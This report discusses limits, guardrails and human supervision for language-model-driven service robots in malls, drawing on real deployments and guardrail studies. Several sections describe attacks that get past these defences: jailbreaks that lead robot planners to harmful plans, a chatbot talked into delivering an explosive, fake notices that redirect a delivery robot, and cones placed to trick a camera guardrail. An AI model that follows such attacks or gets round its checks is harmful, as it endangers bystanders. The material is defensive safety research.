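A robot confined to a mall can still do anything there that its body and model allow. *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025), a systematic review, describes robots for malls and airports that can find their destination from a request for the nearest pharmacy across from the information desk. Others arrange equipment, adjust a venue's layout and clean up. A robot with those skills could block a fire exit with display stands without leaving its mapped area.

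Developers often want to use robots with broad skills in narrow settings. Lotte Innovate, the technology company of the South Korean retail group Lotte, plans to have robots count stock and patrol shops after closing time, according to ZDNet Korea's *롯데 휴머노이드, 계단 마라톤 수행* (2026). It also wants a single humanoid that can work in many industries, including dangerous jobs in chemical plants, and follow workers' commands in ordinary language. A shop that bought such a robot for night patrols might also get skills it doesn't need, which an attacker could exploit.

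Where the company can build them in, limits on capability are therefore more reliable than limits on location. A robot without arms cannot reach out and push a display stand wherever it is, but a robot with arms is safe only while something keeps it in the right place.

### Hangzhou's traffic robots

Hangzhou put its traffic robots in crowded places but allowed them to do very little. Fifteen have worked at junctions and around the West Lake tourist area since 1 May 2026. People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a 1.88-metre machine on a four-wheeled base that makes eight kinds of traffic gesture in time with the lights. It uses a large language model to answer spoken questions. When its cameras detect a rider without a helmet or over the stop line, it asks the rider to correct this. If three reminders have no effect, it sends a record to a traffic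 police centre.

A person at the centre then decides what to do, according to The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, which adds that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. Permitted tasks also vary by place. *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026), on the city government's website, reports that the robots mainly guide pedestrians and give directions in tourist areas but concentrate on violations by riders at major junctions.

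The maker, SUPCON Information, says the robots move between pre-set positions from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, and that police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the robot's weight as 98 kilograms. It also reports that nearly 50 of the robots work in about eight cities, and that SUPCON expects close to 200 by the end of the year, about as many as the example company plans.

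Limiting what the robots can do makes their recognition errors easier to tolerate. By August, SUPCON had counted more than 170,000 warnings and claimed an accuracy above 95 per cent. If 5 per cent of the warnings were wrong, about 8,500 went to people who had done nothing wrong. An undeserved reminder briefly annoys a cyclist, but the same error could be serious if the robot were allowed to hold people.

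As with the marathon robots, a bystander might influence what these robots say, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the language model can also affect how they move.

There is little independent evidence of how well the robots work. Reuters could not verify the company's figures, and The Next Web found no published audit of the robots' accuracy. People's Daily gave a total of 647.7 operating hours by late June, but 15 robots working eight hours a day since 1 May would have accumulated about 6,700. Either the robots worked far less or the total leaves some of them out. None of the accounts mentions an injury. Even if there were none, 648 hours would show only, by the 3/*n* rule, that injuries happen less than once in about 216 hours.

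### The parking attendant in Seoul

The humanoid that directs cars at a Seoul shopping mall has much tighter limits. Segye Ilbo's *로봇이 지하주차장 안내 업무 수행* (2026) reports that the trial at Lotte World Tower and Mall was to run from 30 November to 18 December 2026. The robot works at one spot on the second basement level, in front of a supermarket, for five hours each weekday. Posts around it keep cars and pedestrians at a distance, and a safety manager stays on site to check that the robot works properly.

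These precautions make an accident unlikely, but they limit what the managers can learn from the trial. They can learn whether drivers understand the robot, whose movements were still awkward on its first day, according to SBS. Because the posts keep children away, the trial won't show how the robot would behave next to a curious child. The trial also adds a worker instead of replacing one. It lasts only 75 hours (fifteen weekdays at five hours each), so even if no accident occurs, the true rate could still be one accident in every 25 hours.

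### The comparison with self-driving cars

Regulators of self-driving cars have set limits of this kind for years. They use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car may drive itself. In its first permit for a driverless passenger service, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise to run 30 cars on selected streets in San Francisco, at up to 30 miles an hour (48 kilometres an hour), between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The cars could not operate in heavy rain, fog or smoke, or in hail, sleet or snow. Someone on the street could have checked most of these limits with a map, a clock and a speed gun.

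Barez, who argued for safety layers outside the model, doubts that such limits carry over to robots indoors. He points out that roads have maps, traffic laws and predictable shapes, and that engineers can test cars through millions of hours of simulation. A kitchen, school or hospital room has no equivalent, and he thinks no factory test can predict what a model will do when the robot encounters an unfamiliar object there.

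Research in places similar to malls supports him, though malls are not among his examples. *Walking with Robots* (2026) used videos of cleaning robots in airports to study the trouble they cause as they move among travellers. When a robot stopped suddenly, the people around it had to do the same. The paper also points out that the meaning of a space changes from one metre to the next, so standing in front of a counter is different from standing behind it. In a mall, a robot that stops in the middle of a wide hall is a nuisance, but if it stops at the foot of a moving escalator, people may pile up against it. A map of only walls and floor would not show this difference.

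Robotics practitioners interviewed for *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) also found public places hard to design for. One thought robots would inevitably fail in the most complex and unpredictable places, so designers should plan how to immediately limit the damage.

Barez's objection is convincing for a mall full of shoppers but weaker for a closed one, because the owner controls the building more than a city controls its streets. The owner can send everyone home, lock the doors, clear the floor and paint lanes, which gives the robot some of the structure that a road provides. The objection is therefore a reason to choose the robot's setting carefully rather than to give up on delimiting it.

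The marathon robot that Barez mentions shows how much a setting can contribute to a good result. It ran the Beijing half marathon in under 51 minutes, on a route mapped in advance, in its own lane and with a support crew behind it. Its time is little evidence of how it would manage on a pavement with other people.

### Four settings in the example mall

The example mall could use the robots at night when it is locked and empty, in the service corridors behind the shops, in the car park, or in the concourse during opening hours. Robots could do 57 guard-hours of patrol and directions work by day and 19 by night. The last column of the table shows these hours, with an invented split of the daytime hours among the corridors, car park and concourse.

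| Setting | Risks that shrink | Risks that stay | Guard-hours a robot could cover in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked and empty at night | Collisions, frightened visitors, casual manipulation | Intruders, injury to night staff, fleet compromise | 19 |
| Service corridors | Contact with children and frail visitors, most strangers' instructions | Trapping someone against a wall, blocked escape routes, dishonest insiders, fleet compromise | 11 |
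| Car park | Dense crowds | Moving cars, people hidden between them, strangers' instructions, fleet compromise | 15 |
| Concourse in opening hours | None, unless other limits are added | All of those described so far | 31 |

In a service corridor the robot meets adults who work there every day and can be trained to deal with it. But the passages are narrow. A robot 60 centimetres wide in the middle of a corridor 1.5 metres wide leaves 45 centimetres on each side, too little for a wheelchair or a loaded trolley. If the robot hits someone there, it is also more likely to trap them against a wall. Many service corridors are escape routes as well, so the robot needs places to pull aside.

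People are further apart in a car park, but a robot that misdirects a driver can cause a much heavier collision than it could by hitting someone itself. Patrolling a car park is easier than directing its traffic. Herald Business reports that Seoul's Dongdaemun district introduced a robot that checks a public car park beneath a primary school for heat and gas leaks 30 times a day. The district planned to test it throughout June and start full operation in July.

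The number of people in each place also affects how many try to misuse the robot. The next table uses invented headcounts and the same invented rates as before, one attempt per 1,000 people and one success per 1,000 attempts.

| Setting | People a day | Tries a year | Chance of at least one success a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked and empty at night | 15 | about 5 | 0.5% |
| Service corridors | 500 | about 180 | 17% |
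| Car park | 15,000 | about 5,500 | 99.6% |
| Concourse | 30,000 | about 11,000 | nearly 100% |

Moving the robots from the concourse to the car park halves the number of attempts to manipulate them but hardly changes the chance that one succeeds. The company would improve safety more by limiting who may instruct the robots. They can show drivers where to go without taking instructions from them.

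### Who remains in an empty building

A large market in eastern China already uses robots after hours. Xinhua's *"World's supermarket" Yiwu gets robot security guards* (2026) reports that 16 robot dogs start patrolling the Yiwu International Trade Market at 10 p.m., looking for fires and intruders with thermal and ordinary cameras. A manager said a robot takes an hour and a half to cover an area that took human patrols two and a half hours. He did not say how many intruders or fires the robots had found or missed, so the comparison covers only speed.

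Once the shoppers have left and the doors are locked, most of the risk from bystanders is gone. The people still inside differ more from one another than shoppers do. They may be cleaners or contractors, who have a right to be there, or burglars. A man asleep in a toilet cubicle at closing time may be drunk, ill or hiding.

A robot that reported every person it saw would therefore be of little use. If 15 workers each pass it once a night, it sees them 5,475 times a year. With two break-ins a year (another invented figure), it would send more than 2,700 reports about workers for each one about a burglar, and the guard would soon stop checking them. Electronic badges would solve most of this problem, but the robot would not report a burglar carrying a stolen badge.

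The estimate of a 0.5 per cent chance of manipulation leaves out burglars, who are few but have a strong motive and time to prepare. If they fooled the robot in half of the two break-ins each year, they would succeed once a year on average, about 180 times as often as the workers.

However, an empty building makes some ways of tricking the robot harder. A false warning that might go unnoticed among hundreds of remarks during the day stands out at night, when any unfamiliar voice is a reason to call a guard. The robot can safely stop for anyone who shouts at it, as long as it also raises the alarm.

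Restricting the robots to night patrols does not protect against a compromise of the whole fleet. Someone who takes over the control service could use the robots to film the stock, follow the remaining guard or report that all is well during a burglary. If the limit on hours is only a setting in the same software, the intruder can also send the robots out during the day. Limits on area don't prevent shared failures either. The Next Web reports that more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu froze in traffic in the city of Wuhan, but it does not give the cause.

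The setting affects how much harm a fleet failure causes. Suppose the company uses robots only at night and keeps one guard in each mall. If all the robots fail, it has to fill 40 posts, and the agency in the earlier example could supply 60 guards at short notice. Night staff would be at greater risk until the replacements arrived, but the malls could open in the morning as usual. Under the original plan, the company would have to fill 240 posts for the next day shift.

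### What the limits cost

Limiting where and when the robots work reduces the savings that made the plan attractive. With robots only at night, the company could remove at most one of the eight guards on duty over 24 hours in each mall. Also using robots in the corridors and the car park by day would free 26 guard-hours, or about two more guards. This would cut three of the eight posts without putting a robot in the concourse, but the company would have to subtract the wages of the people who supervise the robots from its savings.

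A narrow setting also weakens the case for a general-purpose robot. Checking an empty building for heat and intruders does not require conversation or open-ended planning, and Xinhua mentions neither in its account of the Yiwu robots. A simpler patrol robot might do the job as well while giving an attacker fewer capabilities to misuse. The company should buy the more capable robot only if it can name a task in that setting that the simpler one cannot do.

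The guards who remain may face more danger. At night, one guard would handle all five hours of alarms, disputes and emergencies now shared by two. By day, with four guards instead of six, each guard's share of this work would rise from two and a half hours to three and three-quarters. The number of fights would stay the same, but a guard would be more likely to arrive at one alone. The company should count injuries to guards in the result. Otherwise, visitors and robots could look safer only because guards were taking on more of the danger.

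Limiting the robot's setting is worth these drawbacks, mainly because it makes a meaningful test possible. Testers cannot try everything that 30,000 visitors might do, but they can list most of what happens in a locked corridor on a weeknight, including a spilled bucket, a trolley left across the passage and a cleaner wearing headphones, and test the robot on each many times. The company can also discover failures there while few people are in the robot's way.

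### How limits loosen

The company may keep to its limits for a few months and then relax them. After a quiet winter, a manager might let the robots run until the shops open, then use them to help with the morning queue. Each step looks small, so the robots could end up working among children without anyone explicitly deciding to put them there.

The real deployments have already expanded, or their owners plan to expand them. Hangzhou's first robots could watch only one direction at a junction. LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) reported in September that an upgrade had enabled them to turn and follow the traffic. On 1 November, walking humanoids from another maker joined the marathon patrols. The Yiwu robots also monitor crowds by day. In Seoul, the company planned from the start to move from parking to facility management and security.

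Some companies openly plan to widen a robot's setting as they gain experience. Lotte's hotel company wants to start with humanoids that carry supplies and help clean rooms in areas that guests do not use, according to The Korea Herald's *Lotte Hotel to develop humanoid robots for hotel services*. It would move them to reception duties once it has collected data and the technology is stable. This order is sensible, but "stable" needs a numerical threshold. The company also aims to begin using commercial humanoids throughout its properties by 2030, and this fixed date may put pressure on whoever judges the data.

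Makers may also favour a crowded setting from the start. Meng Yuan of DEEP Robotics told Zhang that marathon security suits robots as a first job because the work is repetitive, the crowds are dense and the event is short. Repetition does make a task easier to automate, but a safety assessor would see dense crowds as a reason to wait.

Regulators can quickly withdraw permission to operate in a wider setting, as they did with Cruise's driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* records that Cruise applied in December 2022 to enlarge its operating domain. The commission agreed in August 2023, although San Francisco had asked it to make the cars meet safety requirements first, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Within weeks, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve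 its fleet, and in October it suspended the driverless permits, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). The suspension followed a collision that seriously injured a pedestrian. The DMV also accused Cruise of failing to disclose the full details, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

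We cannot conclude from one collision that the wider permit caused the injury, and other driverless cars kept their permission. At the time of the August decision, Waymo's cars could already drive in rain and fog throughout San Francisco at up to 65 miles an hour, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Widening a setting can therefore be justified, but the decision should rest on evidence from conditions similar to the new ones.

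### Evidence to require before each widening

Good results in an easy setting prove little about a harder one. Suppose the robots spend a year in the closed mall and pass each of the 15 workers once a night without touching anyone. By the 3/*n* rule, those 5,475 encounters would put the true contact rate below about one in 1,800. If every visitor to the concourse passes a robot once, that rate would still allow up to 16 contacts a day. Shoppers also include toddlers and people who cannot step aside, so the real number could be higher.

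California's rules for self-driving cars address this problem by requiring evidence from the new conditions. A maker of ordinary-sized vehicles must certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" before it applies to deploy them, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*. It needs at least 100,000 miles in total before driverless commercial service, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Seven kinds of change, including one as small as a change in the days of operation, require a modified permit with further mileage and safety evidence.

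A mall should count the robot's encounters with people rather than its miles, because a robot can cover many miles in an empty hall. The table lists suggestions for what the example company should have before each step.

| Next step | Evidence to have first |
|---|---|
| Patrols in the closed mall | The robot has passed the acceptance test. In drills it has found actors playing a burglar, a cleaner and an unconscious person. One guard can stop it and move it aside. |
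| Service corridors | At least 5,000 encounters with night staff have caused no injury. The robot has cleared the corridor in repeated evacuation drills. |
| Car park | It has stopped for moving cars, and for a child dummy that appears between parked ones, in glare and in poor light. Drivers have understood its signals. |
| Part of the concourse, with all guards on duty | Contact tests show tolerable forces for a toddler and a frail adult. Testers have repeated the manipulation tests in the visitors' languages. |
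| Concourse with fewer guards | Injuries, false accusations and missed emergencies are no more frequent than with guards alone. Replacement guards have arrived in time in an unannounced drill. |

The concourse trial would produce evidence quickly. With 30,000 encounters a day, 100 days without an injury would put the injury rate below about one in a million encounters, or 11 injuries a year in this mall. That might still be too many, and the company should compare it with the guards' record before replacing any of them.

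Limits should change one at a time. If the robots move to the car park and start taking visitors' questions in the same week, nobody can tell which change caused a new problem. A robot with a different body also counts as a new robot. Hangzhou's record with wheeled machines, for example, provides little evidence about whether a walking one will fall on a spectator.

The manager whose budget depends on the savings should not decide alone whether to allow the robot into a wider setting. A safety officer or outside assessor should have to agree, using thresholds the company wrote down before the trial began. Permission for each wider setting should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless someone presents the evidence again.

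After any serious injury, successful manipulation of a robot or unexplained movement, the company should return the robots to the previous setting while it investigates. This works only if it can still staff the area they leave. Before it lets the concourse guards go, it needs a contract to bring enough of them back within hours. Otherwise, a manager with no guards to call will be tempted to keep running a robot that may be unsafe.

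## Enforcing the limits by technical barriers and human supervision

The example company could write every limit for the closed mall into the system prompt in an afternoon, and the robots would usually follow them. But nothing guarantees that the model will put the prompt ahead of what it hears from visitors or reads on signs. Penn Engineering describes how a fictional pretext led a robot's controlling chatbot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's guardrails.

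Telling the model to check its own plans has the same weakness, because an attack that corrupts its planning also corrupts the check. A limit is dependable only if something outside the model can block the plan.

### Layers that do not rely on the model

The lowest layer is mechanical. A clutch that slips at 30 newton metres limits an arm's push to 50 newtons at 60 centimetres from the joint, whatever the software commands. At 30 centimetres the same clutch allows 100 newtons, so a tester should measure the force near the joint as well as at the hand.

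To enforce limits on speed and distance, the robot can carry a laser scanner with its own small computer, which slows the wheels as anything comes near. The computer doesn't need to distinguish a cleaner from a trolley. If someone covers the scanner, the computer should treat the missing signal as an obstacle and stop the robot.

A location boundary enforced by software needs a margin. If the robot's estimate of its position can be wrong by 30 centimetres and it needs another 38 to stop from 0.5 metres per second, the software has to start braking about 70 centimetres before the forbidden line. Physical barriers such as locked doors and high kerbs don't depend on the robot's position estimate.

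A fixed list of actions works only if it also restricts the details of each action. "Go to" limits very little if the model can choose any destination, while "patrol route 3" leaves it almost nothing to misuse. Authenticated commands also let the robot check who gave an order, because the supervisor's radio attaches a digital signature that a stranger cannot produce by speaking. A final check compares the whole plan with the rules before the robot moves.

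| Layer | What has to work | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical force limit | The clutch or other part that gives way | The blow from an arm already in motion; a fall |
| Speed and distance control | The scanner, its computer and the brakes | Contact above or below the height the scanner covers |
| Location boundary | The map and the position estimate | Harm inside the permitted area |
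| Fixed list of actions | The software that rejects everything else | A permitted action at the wrong moment |
| Authenticated commands | Secret keys and the people who hold them | A harmful order from a deceived or dishonest supervisor |
| Separate plan check | The rules and the description of the surroundings | Anything missing from either |

An inspector can test the first three with a force gauge, a dummy and a tape measure. Plan checks are harder to assess. DARPA, the US defence research agency, considers current assurance methods inadequate for robots that follow natural-language instructions in open environments.

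Several safety layers help most when they fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, visitors made 10,950 attempts a year to misuse the robots in one mall. If two checks each miss one attempt in 100 and their misses are independent, about one attempt a year gets past both. If both checks always miss the same attempts, about 110 get through and the second check adds nothing. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* therefore argues that a guardrail should share no parameters with the planner and as little training data as possible. The paper concedes that this is hard to ensure when the guardrail is itself a large model, because models from different companies may have been trained on the same data.

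### RoboGuard: from general rules to a corrected plan

RoboGuard is a guardrail from 2025 by several of the researchers who built RoboPAIR. It works out what general safety rules mean in the robot's current surroundings. In the example mall, it would take these steps:

1. The operator writes rules in plain language, such as "keep exits clear".
2. The robot supplies a graph of its surroundings, which lists objects and regions and how they connect. The east fire door is one of the regions.
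3. A second language model turns the rules into constraints for this particular place. It writes them in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. The rule about exits might become G(¬wait(east_door)), which means "at all times, do not wait at the east door".
4. Conventional software turns the constraints into an automaton, a program that checks the plan one action at a time. A plan to go to the east door, wait there and then inspect the food court fails at the second action.
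5. The software looks for a plan that satisfies the constraints, here by leaving out the wait.

The software in the last two steps does not interpret language, so nobody can talk it into an exception. The guardrail's safety therefore depends on the constraints from the third step being correct.

In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) tested how well the RoboGuard guardrail blocks attacks meant to make a robot plan something harmful. They took 70 harmful behaviours from RoboGuard's own test set, used RoboPAIR to write the attacks, and gave the guardrail a graph from mapping software that had run on a real wheeled robot. They counted an attack as successful if the harmful result appeared in the final plan. Of the 70 attacks, 69 succeeded without a guardrail and four succeeded with RoboGuard.

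This is a large improvement, although with 70 attacks the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 per cent. Taheri and colleagues also had a reason to look for RoboGuard's faults, since they were presenting a rival system. But their explanation of the failures is convincing because they traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to a wrong constraint. In one case, the attacker wanted to disable a carbon monoxide detector by unplugging it, but the constraint only forbade the robot to switch it off. In another, the second model forbade the robot to turn an oven *off*, so the software approved a plan that left it running with its door open.

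An operator can catch some of these errors in advance. In a mall that changes little from night to night, an engineer can read the constraints once, correct them and lock them. The second model then needs to write new constraints only when the layout changes, and someone can approve them before the next patrol.

### Dividing a request into safe and harmful parts

A visitor might ask a guard robot to lead an injured woman to the first-aid room and then wait in front of a fire exit. Refusing the whole request would leave her without help. Taheri and colleagues designed their system, RuleGraph, to drop the harmful part of a request like this and carry out the rest.

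RuleGraph first splits the request into tasks and assesses each in the context of the others, since two harmless tasks can be dangerous together. It then sets a goal that includes only the acceptable tasks. For each relevant safety rule, a language model writes a separate plan to reach that goal, and a judge checks the plan against the rule. The system merges the plans in pairs, checking each merged plan against the rules for both originals, until a single plan satisfies every rule. The judge never sees the planner's explanation, so a persuasive one cannot get a dangerous plan approved.

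The comparison included two more guardrails. SafePlan screens the request and then verifies the plan, while the other guardrail uses a single model to check one plan for every kind of problem. The last two columns of the table show results for 97 longer requests, most of which mixed legitimate tasks with one attack.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded, of 70 | The same when the attacker saw the guardrail's decisions | Attacks that succeeded, of 97 longer requests | Longer requests handled correctly |
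|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | not tested | 97 | 0 |
| Single reviewing model | 3 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| SafePlan | 2 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| RoboGuard | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 entirely safe requests, so it did not stop the attacks by refusing everything. But although none of the 97 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent. The separate plans may also matter less than they seem to. When the researchers replaced them with one plan that had to satisfy all the rules, only two of the 97 attacks succeeded, though the robot handled fewer requests correctly.

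RuleGraph takes a lot of computing. With ten relevant rules, it needs at least ten plans and up to nine combined ones, each of which must be checked separately. That may be acceptable for a patrol the robot prepares before closing time, but a visitor with an urgent question would have to wait.

All these tests gave the software a correct written description of the scene, and the attacks were text only. None included a misleading sign or a camera error, such as a fire door identified as a cupboard. If the description is false, a guardrail can apply its rules correctly and still approve a dangerous plan.

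### Rules that depend on what the robot sees

CORE, the system mentioned earlier that uses camera images to determine what is safe, works without a prepared description. In *Contextual safety reasoning and grounding for open world robots*, a model generates short rules from each image, such as "avoid the area around the wet-floor sign" or "do not pass between these cones". A second program finds the objects in the image. CORE then uses distance measurements to mark safe and unsafe squares on a floor grid.

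The last step uses a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary of an unsafe area. If *h* is the distance to the nearest boundary in metres, CORE is set to let *h* shrink by at most 0.25*h* per second. The robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second from 2 metres away and 0.1 metres per second from 0.4 metres away, and it must stop at the boundary. Within this limit, CORE changes the planned motion as little as possible.

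In 30 simulated trials, the robot's ordinary controller steered it toward a place it should have avoided. CORE prevented this in 28 trials. A version whose model had to write its rules before seeing the place prevented it in five, and plain obstacle avoidance in none. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 such trials, and most of its errors came from misidentifying a hazard or putting it in the wrong place on the grid.

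CORE has to recognise a hazard before the robot reaches it, but its model took an average of 4.1 seconds per image. A robot moving at 1.34 metres per second travels 5.5 metres in that time. The method therefore suits cones and signs better than running children, so the mall still needs a fast scanner to detect them. CORE also guarantees only that at least 90 per cent of journeys will be safe, provided that the researchers estimated the model's errors correctly. If five robots each made one patrol an hour from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., that guarantee would allow three or four unsafe patrols a night.

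The trials included no attempt to deceive the cameras. Since CORE treats a row of cones as a barrier, a thief might keep the robot out of a corridor by placing cones there. The company could let CORE add restrictions but never remove the fixed ones, and have it report every new barrier to a person. At worst, a false sign would then cause a missed patrol that someone knows about.

### Safe actions that nobody authorised

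A robot can obey every safety rule and still do the wrong job. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot ordered to take medicine to station 101. On the way, it reads a notice that redirects all deliveries to station 103. The new route is free of obstacles and the robot stays within the speed limit, so a safety check would allow the delivery even though nobody with authority has changed the destination.

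One system requires an authorised person to sign a mission before the robot starts. The mission names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the numerical limits and the time at which permission ends. Software labels each piece of information by its source, and text from a camera can never change the destination. A check that doesn't use a language model then compares every proposed action with the signed mission, and a separate safety check must also approve the action.

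Chepuri and Srivastava tried to redirect two models with false instructions in 240 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of its 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these proposals. They also wrote 11 unauthorised actions that broke no safety rule, so that the safety check alone would accept them, and it accepted all 11. Both checks together blocked all 11 and still allowed seven legitimate actions.

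The trials tested only proposed actions in text, without a robot or simulator. The system also doesn't verify the robot's position, so it could approve an otherwise correct action in the wrong room. In an early trial, the check approved a return to base when the battery wasn't low because the researchers had forgotten to include the low-battery requirement in the mission. The perfect score therefore shows that the software enforced the missions as written, not that operators will write good ones.

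Missions are harder to write for guards than for couriers, because a delivery has one destination while a guard has to deal with whatever happens. If the company signs a mission that lets the robot go anywhere and talk to anyone, the check will block very few actions. A narrow standing mission for patrols, plus a short one for each incident, would work better. For the open door in the earlier example, the supervisor could sign permission to go to door 14, film it and return within ten minutes. The robot would then refuse to wait at a fire exit because the mission doesn't include it, without having to judge whether waiting there is dangerous.

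Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, going to a marked safe place and asking for help. False warnings would remain a problem, because a stranger could trigger one of these actions by shouting that the robot is on fire.

### When a refusal is dangerous

A check that can only block actions can leave the robot in an unsafe position. *Modular Safety Guardrails* describes a household robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. The paper instead proposes combining a decision gate, which checks whether the plan makes sense, with an action gate, which limits the robot's movements. In this example, the decision gate would let the robot continue if the action gate could keep it a metre from the child instead of the usual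 30 centimetres, and the robot would put the pan down further away.

The paper presents an argument but no experiments, so the company could not cite it as evidence that a product works. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) provide some support for correcting actions. They trained guardrails to steer an AI system back to safety. In simulated driving, the guardrails prevented collisions while the system continued its task, but a simulated road is very different from a crowded food court.

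A refusal can leave a guard robot standing where it is not allowed to stop, such as in front of an exit. The robot needs a simple way to leave each of these places without approval from the planning model. If it cannot move safely, a person has to take over.

### What a remote operator can see and stop

A remote operator sees only what the robot's cameras show, and may miss a child behind it. The operator can ask a frightened visitor what happened, but cannot smell smoke or feel a wheel pressing on a foot. Fixed ceiling cameras on a separate network give the operator a second view, which can also help reveal that an intruder has taken over the robot and is sending old pictures.

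Delay limits what an operator can prevent. Suppose the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, the operator takes one second to react and the stop command takes another 0.2 seconds to arrive (invented values). At 1.34 metres per second, the robot travels two metres before it starts to brake and another 0.9 metres while braking at the rate assumed earlier. At 0.5 metres per second, it travels about 0.9 metres in total. If the operator is looking at another robot and takes ten seconds to notice, the faster robot travels more than 13 metres in that time.

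Remote operators therefore cannot be the main protection against collisions. They are more useful against harm that builds up over minutes, such as when a robot blocks an exit, follows a teenager or repeats a false announcement.

Asking operators to approve every risky plan may not help much either. Suppose a robot asks for approval 40 times a shift and one plan in 1,000 is harmful. An operator would see a harmful plan about once every 25 shifts, and would probably stop reading the plans closely. The company should ask for fewer approvals and insert occasional test plans that an attentive person would reject. The share of test plans that operators catch directly measures their attention. The organizations running the public deployments described earlier do not appear to have published such figures, so the company would have to collect its own.

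### What the robot should do when nobody answers

The robot and the control room should exchange a signal at least every second. If the robot misses several signals, it should assume nobody can see it, stop any task that needs supervision and accept no new ones. It should do the same when the link works but the operator does not respond.

What happens next depends on where it is:

- If a person is touching the robot or lying near it, the robot stays still and sounds a local alarm.
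- If it is blocking an exit or an escalator and the way is clear, it moves slowly to the nearest marked waiting place.
- Anywhere else, it stops and displays a telephone number that reaches a person.

A small controller with fixed rules should make this choice, because the planning model may be faulty. Similarly, Chepuri and Srivastava argue that the model must not gain direct control of the motors if the authorisation check crashes. A humanoid should also sit or lower itself before its battery runs down.

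If every robot returns to its charging room when it loses its connection, a thief could take them all off patrol with a single jamming device. A lost connection should trigger an alarm that sends a human guard to the robot's last known position. The alarm needs a different route from the robot's own link, such as a wired base station that detects the lost signal.

### How many operators the robots need

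Suppose each robot needs help twice an hour, for three minutes each time. Twenty robots then create 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 minutes of work an hour. Two operators have exactly 120 minutes between them, which leaves no time for breaks, long calls or simultaneous calls. The queue of calls would tend to grow throughout the shift, so three operators are the practical minimum. One operator can only just manage eight robots, which create 48 minutes of work an hour.

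The next table uses a standard formula for queues. It assumes that calls come at random moments, vary in length with an average of three minutes, and keep coming at the same rate while other robots wait.

| Robots | Operators on duty | Share of time each is busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 2 | 40% | 23% | 34 seconds |
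| 20 | 2 | 100% | nearly all | grows without limit |
| 20 | 3 | 67% | 44% | 80 seconds |
| 20 | 4 | 50% | 17% | 16 seconds |

The 12-minute figure is too high if a waiting robot makes no further calls. In that case, the average wait for eight robots sharing one operator is about three minutes. Even that is too long for someone who has collapsed, so urgent calls should go to the front of the queue and to a guard in the building at the same time.

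Larger control rooms need proportionally less spare capacity. By the same formula, 24 operators could serve all 200 of the company's robots with an average wait of about 13 seconds, if every robot were on duty. To cover every shift, the company would have to employ considerably more than 24 people.

These averages hold only while the robots need help at different times. If a bad update makes all 200 request help at once and each call still takes three minutes, the last robots wait 24 minutes. With 20 robots and three operators, the last robots wait 18 minutes. The calls would probably take longer too, because steering one robot round an obstacle does not repair a shared fault. Hiring a few more people would barely help. Besides the group stop command described earlier, the company needs enough people in the buildings to manage without robots and a rule for recognising a shared fault.

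One such rule could be to treat the same unexplained fault in two robots within ten minutes as a shared failure. The operator would then stop all the robots in that mall without investigating each one. This will sometimes take five working robots out of service for an hour, which is a minor loss in a closed building with a guard on duty.

### A drill for the example mall

Before removing any guards, the company should rehearse a robot failure after closing time. The staff on duty should know that a drill will happen that month but not when. A technician marks squares on the floor to represent fire exits and loads a test mission that sends a robot into one of them. The robot then ignores requests to move, while an actor plays a cleaner who needs to get past. The scanners and force limits stay on throughout.

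In the first part, one robot misbehaves. In the second, on another night, all five do so within a minute of each other.

| Order | Who acts | One robot | All five robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote operator | Stops the robot and telephones the guard | Stops all five after the second fault, then telephones the guard and the duty manager |
| 2 | Guard | Checks that nobody is hurt and pushes the robot clear of the exit | Does the same, starting with the exit that people need |
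| 3 | Duty manager | Keeps the other four under closer watch | Calls in replacement guards and warns the teams at the other 39 malls |
| 4 | Technician | Disconnects the robot and copies its records | Isolates the mall's robot network and compares prompts and software with the approved copies |
| 5 | Duty manager and technician | Return the robot to service only after an inspection on site | Keep all five out of service until they know the cause |

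An observer from outside the robot team should time each step against limits the company set beforehand. Reasonable limits might be 15 seconds from the first fault until the robot is motionless, 30 seconds from the second fault until five robots are motionless, three minutes until the exits are clear, and an hour until the replacement guards arrive. The observer should also check that the operator confirmed the stop on the ceiling cameras instead of relying on the robots' reports.

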